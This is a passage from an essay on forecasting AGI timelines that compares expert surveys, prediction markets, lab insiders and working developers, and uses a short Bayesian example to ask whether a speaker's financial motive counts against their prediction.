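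The survey is also old. Sarma and colleagues call it the most recent large one as of early 2026, but researchers answered it in 2023, before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed. Its forecasts had shifted by thirteen years from one year to the next, so the 2023 answers are unlikely to reflect what the same people would say three years later.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that covered methods for reaching AGI rather than dates. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2028 could sensibly have given the same answer, though sceptics often quote the result as if it meant that AGI is far off. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covers after two years in which labs changed how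 they train models.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, avoids some of these problems. The institute repeatedly asks the same few hundred experts what will happen by specific dates, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who replied. As the early dates pass, the experts will build a track record. In the first results, the typical expert expected slower progress than the leaders of the frontier labs did.

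Forecasting sites update faster. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets now put AGI in the 2030s. They also report that estimates on Metaculus, where volunteers forecast without staking money, have fallen from 50 years away to about five years after 2025. This holds even for a version of the question that requires robotics. Metaculus's users earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, but their AGI forecasts have not yet been tested.

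The most recent forecasts come from individuals. In October 2026 Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, but warned that AI still lacked some common sense (NDTV, *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*). Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. All three know the field well, so their remaining disagreement has more to do with judgment than with access to facts.

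### What people inside the labs can see

Lab staff have used models that nobody outside has tried. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that people inside the leading AI companies talk about AI very differently from people outside (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024).

Seeing the next model early gives insiders only a modest advantage in forecasting. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public heard about it on 7 April. Those six weeks are about a third of a doubling on METR's recent trend, which helps an insider forecast the summer but not much about 2030. Insiders learn more from what outsiders never see, such as which experiments failed, how much computing power the next training run will have and whether progress is speeding up.

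AI Futures Project has a good argument for giving some weight to the views of people at the labs. If none of them expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it. So the fact that some of them do expect it must be some evidence for it, although many of their colleagues disagree.

They are less reliable when they estimate their own productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI was speeding up their work about fourfold. Kokotajlo, who wants to know the real figure and has no reason to understate it, settled on a twofold speedup for coding.

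Forecasters also influence each other. In his list of past forecasts, Lifland says he thinks he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he had been "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had adjusted in the opposite direction, settling on 2060 because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates. He has since made that estimate more than 25 years earlier, so discounting their views didn't help him either.

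Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI. He may have changed it because of what he saw there or because of his colleagues' influence, and an outsider can't tell which.

### What developers can see

A developer at an insurance company sees how well a released model works with a 15-year-old claims system, three half-finished migrations and code that a former colleague never documented. Few people at a frontier lab see a model used in such conditions. Developers' experience is therefore a better guide than benchmarks or the views of lab staff to how far the tools are from working unsupervised in ordinary firms.

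Developers' evidence goes out of date quickly. Someone who gave up on agents in the summer of 2025 has never used one that works as well as those available by December, and Sanfilippo and Woolf both changed their minds after trying newer models. Developers also misjudge their own speed. In METR's first trial, they rated AI's effect on it too favourably.

Developers' concern for their jobs might bias them too, but it isn't clear in which direction. A programmer who fears for their income may take comfort in thinking AI is overrated, or may be alarmed enough to overrate it. In JetBrains' survey, the developers who used agents most were the most likely to expect AI to replace programmers eventually, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking.

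### Whether a motive counts against a claim

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that talk of AGI mainly serves the people who promote it. In their view, the term has no precise meaning, and its definition shifts to suit whoever is raising money. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. It describes claims about AGI as a "cover for abandoning the current social contract". If AGI will soon cure diseases and fix the climate, a government has less reason to pay for mundane solutions now, or to regulate the companies promising AGI.

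Hanna and Bender are right about much of this. The promises have influenced public policy, and the definitions are as loose as they say. Their advice to ask which problems a speaker wants to hide would be good even if AGI arrived next year.

But a motive for making a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. Suppose too that lab leaders would predict it 90% of the time if it was coming by then, and 60% of the time if it wasn't, because the prediction helps them raise money. Hearing the prediction multiplies the listener's odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the chance to about 27%. If the leaders would make the prediction equally often in either case, the chance stays at 20%. The motive therefore makes their prediction weaker evidence for AGI, or no evidence at all. It would be evidence against AGI only if they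 were less likely to make it when it was true than when it was false.

By the same reasoning, people who speak against their interests deserve extra weight. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company and risked losing millions of dollars in shares, according to 80,000 Hours. He and Lifland write that they have "no desire to hype AI". Kokotajlo now leads a group whose influence depends partly on people taking short timelines seriously, but that is a weaker incentive than the shares he was willing to lose. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, which could gain from excitement about superintelligence, but he still thinks an intelligence explosion by 2029 is unlikely.

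Hanna and Bender's essay also claims that AGI doesn't refer to anything imminent. That claim is about technology, so it needs the kind of evidence that developers, researchers and evaluators collect, and evidence about motives can't support it.

### Questions each group can answer

Developers who have maintained payment systems are the right people to judge whether a company can let an agent change one without review, preferably if they have tried a model from the past few months. A lab's chief executive has little useful experience of such work. Lab staff can judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, but only if an outside group such as METR checks the records, because staff tend to overestimate the effect and their employers have AI products to sell.

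Academic researchers can explain where present methods are weak and why. They have been much worse at predicting how long a weakness will last, partly because they see the labs' work late. Experienced forecasters predict next year's benchmark scores well enough to be useful, but even their revenue forecasts have been too low.

No forecaster of any kind, however, has a track record on the date of AGI. Every predicted date so far has either passed without AGI or not yet arrived, unless Huang and Brockman are right that AGI is already here.
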